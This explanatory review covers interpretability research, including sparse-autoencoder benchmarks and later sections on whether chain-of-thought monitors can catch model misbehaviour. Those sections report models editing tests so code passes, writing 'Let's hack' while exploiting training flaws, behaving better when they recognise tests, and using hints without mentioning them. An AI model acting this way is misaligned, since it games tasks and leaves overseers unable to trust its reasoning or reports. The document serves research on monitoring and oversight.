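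Researchers could partly test this by repeating the Qwen experiment with much larger open models, replacing the same layers and training each copy on a task that the original only just manages. This would cost far less than training from the beginning. If the clusters persisted, researchers could measure how the share of successful runs changes with size and try to extrapolate that share instead of a single score. The test would still concern relearning, and it would leave out other influences on what current models can do. Berti and colleagues point out that recent reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning and use extra computation while they answer, whereas most of the curves in this debate show only the effects of model size, pretraining data and pretraining computation.

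## Two communities that interpret language models

The NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities both study how language models produce their outputs, which test scores don't show. They use much the same methods on much the same models, yet for several years they hardly read each other's work. NLP researchers have accused the mechanistic community of renaming old ideas. Researchers have also reported conflicting results about how models learn from examples in a prompt, and about whether the sparse autoencoder, a tool in which safety researchers invested heavily, is better than simpler ones.

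### How there came to be two communities

NLP researchers were publishing analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. They trained probes on models' activations, studied which words attention heads attended to, and looked for single neurons that tracked properties such as sentiment. The BlackboxNLP workshop quickly became one of the most popular at any ACL conference, and in 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

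These researchers also learned to distrust their methods. Some probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a high score was weak evidence of what the trained model had learned. Researchers later added baselines and used simpler probes. Others found that a single neuron could respond to several unrelated concepts, which made it hard to identify the neuron's function.

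The second community started in computer vision. Researchers there mainly explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which are heat maps of influential pixels, but they increasingly doubted that these maps were reliable. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set his group's work apart from saliency maps. The group tried to work out a network's algorithm from its weights by finding circuits, small groups of connected components that together do one job.

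This was new in computer vision. But in 2021 members of the group, by then at Anthropic, began studying language models, which NLP researchers had been studying with similar aims for about five years. The newcomers could easily miss that work because machine-learning research then focused largely on images. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference. NLP researchers seldom read the forums where the newcomers published.

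The two groups clashed in 2023, after the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

NLP researchers nevertheless started to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to students wanting to work on mechanistic interpretability and funders wanting to pay for it. The two communities still differ in some ways. NLP researchers draw more on linguistics and formal language theory, while the mechanistic community is more interested in circuits and prefers machine-learning conferences to ACL conferences.

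### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses of the word. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it gets from input to output. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals qualifies. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the community that grew out of Olah's work and AI safety produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research. The same experiment can therefore be mechanistic or not depending on who ran it:

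| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An NLP researcher disables an attention head and measures the effect | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An NLP researcher trains a probe | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A safety researcher trains the same probe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This definition would exclude most of the community's early work.

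In practice, people have often sorted papers by the research culture they came from. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from other interpretability research. Activation patching is a technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Nanda counted the technique as mechanistic but not the paper he credited for it, and two NLP groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

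### Three cases of alleged renaming

Safety researchers had the same argument among themselves. In a 2023 forum post, one accused colleagues of reinventing or renaming several lines of academic work. Commenters disputed some of these cases and added others.

The critic's main example was superposition, which is also one proposed cause of adversarial examples. Since 2012, machine-learning researchers had used "entanglement" for representations that mix several concepts across the same neurons. In 2017 and 2020, Olah's group called such neurons "polysemantic" and hardly mentioned the earlier literature. Arora and colleagues had already used "superposition" in 2016 to describe how a model represents words with several meanings.

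Researchers in both communities have observed that one neuron can respond to unrelated things, but superposition is a more specific claim. Suppose a network stores two concepts in two neurons, as the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so the concepts are entangled. But the directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes would give each concept its own axis. If the network instead stores three concepts in those two neurons, 120 degrees apart, no rotation can separate them. Activating one concept at a strength of 1 changes the readings of the other two by −0.5 each.

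Only the second situation is superposition. Elhage and colleagues added an account of when superposition benefits a network despite the interference, and they tested it on toy networks. Someone asked the critic whether any older paper had made the same points with similar experiments, and the critic did not name one. The critic acknowledged that Elhage and colleagues had discussed earlier work much more thoroughly than the group's first articles had.

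The complaint is more convincing for contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find out whether a model internally represents a statement as true. They put each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one "no", and trained a classifier on the model's activations to minimise

(*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1)² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²,

where each *p* is the classifier's probability that the statement is true. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when the classifier is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

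A classifier trained on activations is called a probe, and the critic pointed out that others had already trained probes without labels. The new part was using logical consistency in place of labels. But a classifier would score just as well on the formula if it detected some property other than truth that exactly one statement in each pair has. NLP researchers had spent years studying how to tell what a successful probe has actually found, so the missing references would have supplied advice that the method needed.

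The third case, causal scrubbing, came up in the replies. Safety researchers at Redwood Research published it in 2022 as a way to test a hypothesis about a network's internals. Geiger, Icard and Potts had been developing a theory called causal abstraction for the same purpose since 2020. Both methods involve replacing activations with ones from other inputs and checking whether the network behaves as predicted, but the replacements are usually different.

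Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that one of its components holds the sum of the first two. To test whether changing that sum has the predicted effect, a researcher using causal abstraction might run the network on 1, 2 and 3 but insert the component's activation from 4, 5 and 6. The answer should change from 6 to 12, because 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A researcher using causal scrubbing would test whether supposedly irrelevant changes have no effect, by inserting an activation that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, such as the one from 2, 1 and 7. The answer should remain 6. The developers of causal scrubbing replied that they had forgotten to cite the earlier work, which they knew well but thought was importantly different from theirs.

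In all three cases, the shared idea existed before the newcomers named it, and they added to it. Their additions ranged in size from a new training signal for probes to a theory of when networks pack features together.

### Two explanations of in-context learning

In-context learning usually means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without further training. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a capable model answers "small". Researchers have credited two kinds of attention head with this ability.

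Olah's group at Anthropic proposed induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway". In 2022 Olsson and colleagues reported that small models got better at in-context learning at about the time these heads appeared in training, and got worse at it when the researchers disabled the heads.

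The other explanation is function vectors, which two groups discovered independently in 2023. The method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) begins by averaging an attention head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. The researchers then shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the stored average. A head's score is

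*P*(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − *P*(correct answer | shuffled prompt).

Researchers sum the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get a function vector for the task. When they insert this vector into a model's activations, the model can often perform the task without any useful examples.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* had already found some overlap with the other explanation. Some of the most influential heads in the model GPT-J behaved like induction heads, while others had a similar attention pattern on the examples but did not continue repeated random sequences.

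In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two explanations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But the scores were related. A typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high for function vectors.

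They then disabled between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured the models' accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads still reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads, as earlier studies had found.

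But some of the disabled heads scored high on both measures. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost no more accuracy than they did with random heads disabled. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

Most of the disagreement came from the measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, rather than testing tasks with examples. They reasoned that a model that learns from context should predict later tokens better. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, the result reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters, where disabling induction heads did more damage than disabling function-vector heads. The difference shrank as the models grew.

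The reversal makes sense because long texts repeat names and phrases, and an induction head helps a model copy them. Copying doesn't help with a task such as giving opposites, where the answer is usually not in the prompt. The shared name "in-context learning" had led to a jingle error, the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling the older measure "token-loss difference".

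The measure is only part of the explanation. Yin and Steinhardt also cite the heads that do both jobs and the small models used in earlier studies. In their own smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for accuracy.

Their comparison also gives function vectors an advantage. A head gets a high function-vector score by raising the probability of correct answers on tasks with examples, and a high induction score by attending to the right place in a repeated random sequence. Heads selected for their effect on answers should matter more for accuracy than heads selected for where they attend. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by using different tasks to score the heads and to test accuracy, but the two sets of tasks were still similar.

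Induction heads may matter more during training than afterwards. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when accuracy on the tasks began to rise, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads combine both mechanisms, but that fits less well with the finding that disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores harms performance.

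*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason not to treat the two explanations as rivals. It describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue abstract patterns instead of repeating particular words. The outputs of these heads act as function vectors.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

If one neuron can respond to several concepts, researchers need some other unit in which to describe a network. Sparse autoencoders are the mechanistic community's best-known attempt to find one. An autoencoder for the small language model Gemma-2-2B, for example, might turn an activation of 2,304 numbers into a list of 73,728, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild the activation from the few that aren't. Training minimises

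(error in the rebuilt activation)² + λ × (a penalty for active features),

where λ determines how strongly training favours short lists. Each position in the long list has its own direction in activation space, and researchers hope that each of these directions stands for a single concept.

Researchers don't have to specify in advance which concepts a sparse autoencoder should find. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found features in language models for things such as DNA sequences and legal language, and applied the method to models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet. They could also make a model write about a concept by fixing the corresponding feature at a high value. Many safety researchers hoped the method would eventually produce a complete list of the concepts a model uses, which they could search for signs of deception. In a progress report, Google DeepMind's interpretability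 team named scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying their basic science as its two main goals.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers could not check directly whether an autoencoder had found them. They judged an autoencoder mainly by how accurately it rebuilt activations from a given number of features, and by how easily a person or another model could describe what activated each feature.

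### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting concepts and steering models. Most of the group worked at Stanford, in the academic NLP tradition, and they included Potts and Geiger from the causal-abstraction work. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from a public list of labels for the autoencoders' features, so the autoencoders should have had a feature for each one.

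For every concept, another language model wrote 72 passages that contained it, and the researchers paired these with 72 that did not. The supervised methods learned from these examples. To test detection, Wu and colleagues measured how well each method recognised the concept in new passages, some of which used related words in a different sense.

To test steering, they used each method to push the model towards a concept while it followed ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an unreadable response scored zero even if it was full of the concept. For each concept, they chose each method's best steering strength on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

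| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
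| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Sparse autoencoders did worse than subtracting one average from another, both at detecting concepts and at steering the model. Prompting was by far the best way to steer. The probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the autoencoders, so a direction that is excellent for recognising a concept can be nearly useless for changing what the model writes.

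The detection test was easier than it looks. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914, probably because the language model that wrote the passages used telltale words.

Wu and colleagues say that the autoencoders' results partly reflect bad labels. An automatic system wrote the labels, and it tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. The last two rows of the table support this explanation for detection, where choosing the feature with labelled examples instead of by its label raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the change did not improve steering.

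### Choosing better features

Several later papers argue that AxBench steered with the wrong features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how they changed the model's confidence in its next token, which raised the average steering score for Gemma-2-9B from 0.142 to 0.289. The selection method in *From Input to Output* (2026) scored 23.2% higher than unfiltered features on AxBench's concepts, on a measure that combined steering scores with the share of concepts kept.

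In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call their work a partial rebuttal. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they looked for a tag, such as "baseball", whose posts activated it much more than other posts did. They discarded rare tags and features with little influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each one. On several of the sites, steering then performed about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting.

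These results show that the autoencoders contain some good steering features, which AxBench's average hid, but not that an autoencoder can steer towards any concept a user chooses. AxBench fixed the concept first and then looked for a feature, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a good feature. Their tags were also easier for the model to follow, since prompting improved too. But easier tags alone can't explain why autoencoders came close to prompting when Jørgensen and Hansen counted only whether the text included the concept.

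Jørgensen and Hansen also object that prompting is an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow prompts. This objection matters to someone who wants to know whether a feature controls a concept, but not to someone who just wants the model to write about baseball. Even Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model and consider it less useful in products than in research.

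### Google DeepMind's negative results

The most influential criticism came from within the mechanistic community. In a 2025 forum post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a test they had expected sparse autoencoders to pass. The task was to detect harmful user requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training.

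An ordinary linear probe can use everything in an activation, including accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. Smith and colleagues thought that a probe limited to a few autoencoder features would have to use the important concepts, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some of these test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters.

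The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The autoencoders had evidently lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

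In the same project, the researchers looked at the features that best separated the two sets of training prompts and noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so the probes could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. The team removed such accidental differences before the final test. Finding the problem was a success for the feature-based method, but it made the comparison less fair because the fix also helped the linear probe.

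Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple baselines, as well as autoencoders, could reveal spurious correlations and badly labelled data. They had tried several difficult conditions in which they expected autoencoders to help with probing. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they worked harder on the baseline.

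### Random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual measures could distinguish a good autoencoder from a bad one. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. The best type recovered 43% of the known features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

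Researchers trained autoencoders on real language models, keeping some parts random or close to random. These autoencoders did nearly as well as normal ones at producing features that another model could describe (0.87 vs. 0.90) and at identifying concepts from a few features (0.69 vs. 0.72). They did equally well at changing particular facts in a model's activations (0.73 vs. 0.72).

NLP researchers had learned years earlier that probes needed random baselines, and this result suggests that autoencoders do too. But one of the baselines was only partly random. Training could move each feature's direction away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction could therefore turn by about 37 degrees and gain a learned component of up to 0.6 of its length. Because such an autoencoder can learn a good deal, its scores don't mean that random features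 are as good as trained ones, only that a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

### Known and unknown concepts

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that critics tested them on the wrong kind of task. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes tasks in which researchers start with a concept from tasks in which they want to find one. AxBench and the harmful-intent test both started with a concept. If a researcher already has labelled examples, a method designed to use them will unsurprisingly do better than an autoencoder. An autoencoder might be more useful to someone who doesn't yet know which concepts are biasing a model's decisions.

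A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post made the related objection that the model may use a concept slightly different from "harmful intent" as people define it. A linear probe would find the best match for the human definition, while an autoencoder might find the model's version. The fairer test would then be to predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. Smith and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, but thought it would still be a bad sign if autoencoders failed to isolate a concept that people need.

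Sam Marks, a safety researcher who also replied to the post, thinks autoencoders are also useful when researchers know which concept they want to remove but have no examples that separate it from everything else. He and his colleagues had used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it identified people's professions, without any data labelled by gender. He admitted that simply deleting certain words had also worked well on that task, which made him less sure that autoencoders would succeed on harder ones. But he maintained that few other methods could even attempt those harder tasks.

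The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Smith and colleagues said that autoencoders remained useful for exploring unexpected behaviour, and Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds. They still disagree about how often researchers face a problem in which they can't name the concept or collect examples of it, and whether such problems justify the resources that autoencoders require. AxBench can't be used to settle this because it contains no such problems.

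### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Smith and colleagues' team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders and later changed its overall approach to interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, find a similar task for each that can be measured on a current model, and try the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda said that he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was mostly trying to improve how well autoencoders reconstructed activations.

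The team's main example came from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method, which is similar to the simple baseline that beat them in AxBench.

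*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability. Some in the community did not welcome the change. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes the older programme as a slow bet that real understanding of networks will bring benefits nobody can specify in advance. A task chosen beforehand could easily miss such benefits. Google DeepMind's team accepts that researchers can become too good at a substitute task and lose sight of the real problem, but considers it riskier to work without such a task, because researchers can easily mistake an interesting finding for a useful one.

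Christopher Potts, an AxBench researcher, drew almost the opposite lesson. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) agreed that interpretability needed more practical successes, but wanted deeper theory too and advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". He pointed out that when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without, as far as the public knows, examining its internals. He had no example yet of interpretability making a decisive contribution to safety. The work on Sonnet 4.5 later that year came closer, though its method required very little understanding of the model.

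## Whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for a model's reasoning in its activations. Many language models also write out steps in ordinary language before they answer, called a chain of thought, which anyone can read. Researchers first obtained it by telling models to think step by step. Developers have since built reasoning models, which write at length before answering. They train these models mostly with reinforcement learning that rewards a good final answer, whatever steps led to it.

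NLP and explainable-AI researchers ask whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. AI safety researchers ask whether it is monitorable, meaning that a person or program reading it could tell if the model is doing something wrong.

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix some code so that it passes its tests, and the model writes "I'll change the tests" and does so. The model doesn't explain why it didn't fix the code instead, but that one line is enough for a monitor to catch the change. Now suppose a model that screens job applications rejects a woman because of her age but writes that she lacks experience. That explanation is unfaithful, and a monitor reading it would find nothing wrong.

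### The demand for faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees an explanation alongside a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will rely on it. They also argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell wouldn't need the explanation.

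Jacovi and Goldberg thought researchers were applying too strict a standard. Because an explanation simplifies, it will always depart from what the model did on some inputs, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks, instead of asking whether it is faithful.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must disclose all the relevant causes of the answer. They were worried about how people use this written reasoning, and estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

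### Hints that models use without mentioning them

The best-known evidence began with a 2023 study by Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, which rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post, describes this as a test of the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. Both models failed the test, but neither was a reasoning model.

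Later studies mostly used a more direct design:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model changes its answer to A, since the hint probably caused the change.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Another language model usually does the checking.

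Researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models with hints in 2025. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. One prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model arrived at a cosine of 0.8, rewrote this as 4/5, and gave 4 as the result.

These percentages depend heavily on the model and the hint. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked R1's training in reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, repeated some of Anthropic's tests for *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The paper notes that Anthropic had found Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60% faithful with a hint about someone's opinion and 0% faithful with one that looked like code for grading the answer. METR found that such differences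 depended on how the researchers presented the hint.

METR also found a flaw in the tests where the hint gives the correct answer, because a model may reach that answer without using the hint. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice, with no hints, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Some answers counted as hidden uses of a hint may therefore have been lucky guesses. Anthropic's later work corrected for random guessing, but not for guessing after ruling out one or two options.

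Barez and colleagues give evidence that doesn't involve hints. In some math problems, a model writes a wrong intermediate result, such as 16 for the long side of a triangle, and later uses the correct value, 13, without noting the change. It must have found the correct value through steps it didn't write down. They also cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Its activations combined a rough estimate with something like a lookup table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding digits and carrying the one. This second example is weaker because the model wrote its explanation after answering, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer.

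### Unfaithful or incomplete

Some NLP researchers think this evidence proves less than Barez and colleagues claim. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, so any readable account of it has to leave something out.

The researchers ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. As usual, most of the chains of thought, at least 80%, did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. The researchers then tested whether the answers depended on those chains by replacing each one with three dots. With the professor's hint, the smallest model changed its answer in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, while the other two usually did so in fewer than 20%. In another test, they made the model unlearn one written step at a time. With a few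 exceptions, at least half of the chains they could examine from the two Llama models contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one in 16 would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. It hardly rose with more responses when the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares beside an option. They interpret a rise as a sign that the accounts were merely incomplete. But the chance will rise for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If a model did so in 13% of its responses to every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A monitor has only the one chain of thought that led to the model's action.

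Their causal analysis is more persuasive, and it indicates that an unmentioned hint can work partly through the written reasoning. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is A may lead a model to write arguments for A, and those arguments then lead it to answer A. The reasoning affects the answer, even though it omits the opinion that made it one-sided.

Whether to call this omission "unfaithful" or "incomplete" is mostly a matter of wording. The hint test keeps only cases where the hint changed the answer, so the omitted fact is never minor. The experiment with the three dots also suggests why models omit it. Most answers stayed the same without any reasoning, so the models relied little on the text.

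### Why some steps have to be written

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is the main statement of the safety position. It was written by about 40 researchers from AI companies, safety institutes and universities. They accept that chains of thought are incomplete, and cite the hint experiments as evidence. Julian Michael and Ethan Perez, who helped produce that evidence in the 2023 experiment, are co-authors, and Samuel Bowman endorsed the paper. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both this paper and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

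Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a monitor might still work. One, which they call propensity, is that models often write down more than they need to. Models exploiting a flaw in their training or sabotaging a task have written things like "Let's hack". This habit helps a monitor, but a different kind of training could remove it.

The other reason is that some reasoning has to be written out because of how transformers, the networks behind nearly all leading language models, are designed. To produce each token, the model passes its activations through a fixed number of layers in one direction. If a late layer computes a result that needs further work by an earlier layer, the model can send it back only by writing it as a token and reading it again. A calculation with enough successive steps therefore has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most serious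 harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, to require long planning of this kind.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this argument. A model could write down the harmless part of a plan and leave out the incriminating part, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning. The tokens might also carry meanings that people can't decode. Barez and colleagues cite experiments that support this last possibility. Models solved some problems better when they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, particularly after special training. This suggests that they used the extra tokens for computation, regardless of what the tokens meant. Korbak and colleagues reply that models learn from human writing and so, by default, use the text much as people would.

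### METR's harder clues

METR tested the necessity argument by making the hints harder to use. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which made guessing impractical. For each model, it kept only the problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. A model that then solved one of these problems with a hint had almost certainly used the hint.

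The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles. One puzzle was a fake record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. To find out whether a model needed written steps for a clue, METR asked it to solve the clue with no reasoning, and repeated this with 100 variations. A clue counted as trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was right 1% of the time or less. The three kinds of clue that METR had copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model.

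METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one, like Anthropic's, requires the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one is also satisfied if the text contains every major step from the clue to the answer. METR illustrates the difference with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2":

| What the model writes | Strict definition | Relaxed definition |
|---|---|---|
| It dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23 | Unfaithful | Faithful |
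| The image seems to indicate 23 | Faithful | Faithful |
| Divine inspiration gave it the answer 23 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B were not reliably faithful by the strict definition, even with complex clues. They were almost always faithful by the relaxed definition when they needed the written steps. METR examined 21,272 responses to such clues and found only three in which a model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

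To test monitoring directly, METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, each problem with the written reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that had not. It caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial and the chain of thought often failed to mention it. o3 probably caught these responses because they gave a correct answer to a very hard problem without showing work that led to it.

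That advantage may not carry over to other tasks. When a model rejects a job application, people expect only a short, reasonable-sounding argument, so nothing would be conspicuously missing. The responses with clues also came from problems that were too hard for the model, while those without clues came from problems it could solve, and the detector may have picked up that difference. METR also had to instruct the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR thinks this instruction may have made the models mention the clues more often.

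The error rates would also matter more in ordinary use, where misbehaviour is rare. If one response in 1,000 relied on a hidden clue, then in a batch of 100,000 the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 that did and wrongly flag about 3,800 that did not. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it is easy to discard a flagged response and ask for another.

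### Whether the model needs the steps

The hint experiments and METR's results are compatible because they tested different situations. To use the professor's hint, a model only has to copy a letter, which it can do in a single pass through its layers. It doesn't need to mention the hint, so whether it does depends on how it tends to write. To use the Latin phrase, the model has to count 54 characters and add 4,002, which it can't do reliably without writing something down. A model that is equally honest in both cases can therefore omit its use of the easy hint but show its use of the hard one.

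The main question is thus whether the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, and this differs between the cases that worry each community. Barez and colleagues worry about medical, legal and other professional decisions, where a single irrelevant fact could influence a model. METR agrees that the text may be quite unfaithful in such cases, and gives the examples of a model considering a protected characteristic when reviewing a résumé and telling users what they want to hear. Safety researchers worry mostly about long, deliberate plans. If a model rarely mentions the hints it uses, that is a good reason not to trust its written diagnosis, but it is little evidence about whether a model could plan a cyberattack without leaving traces in the text.

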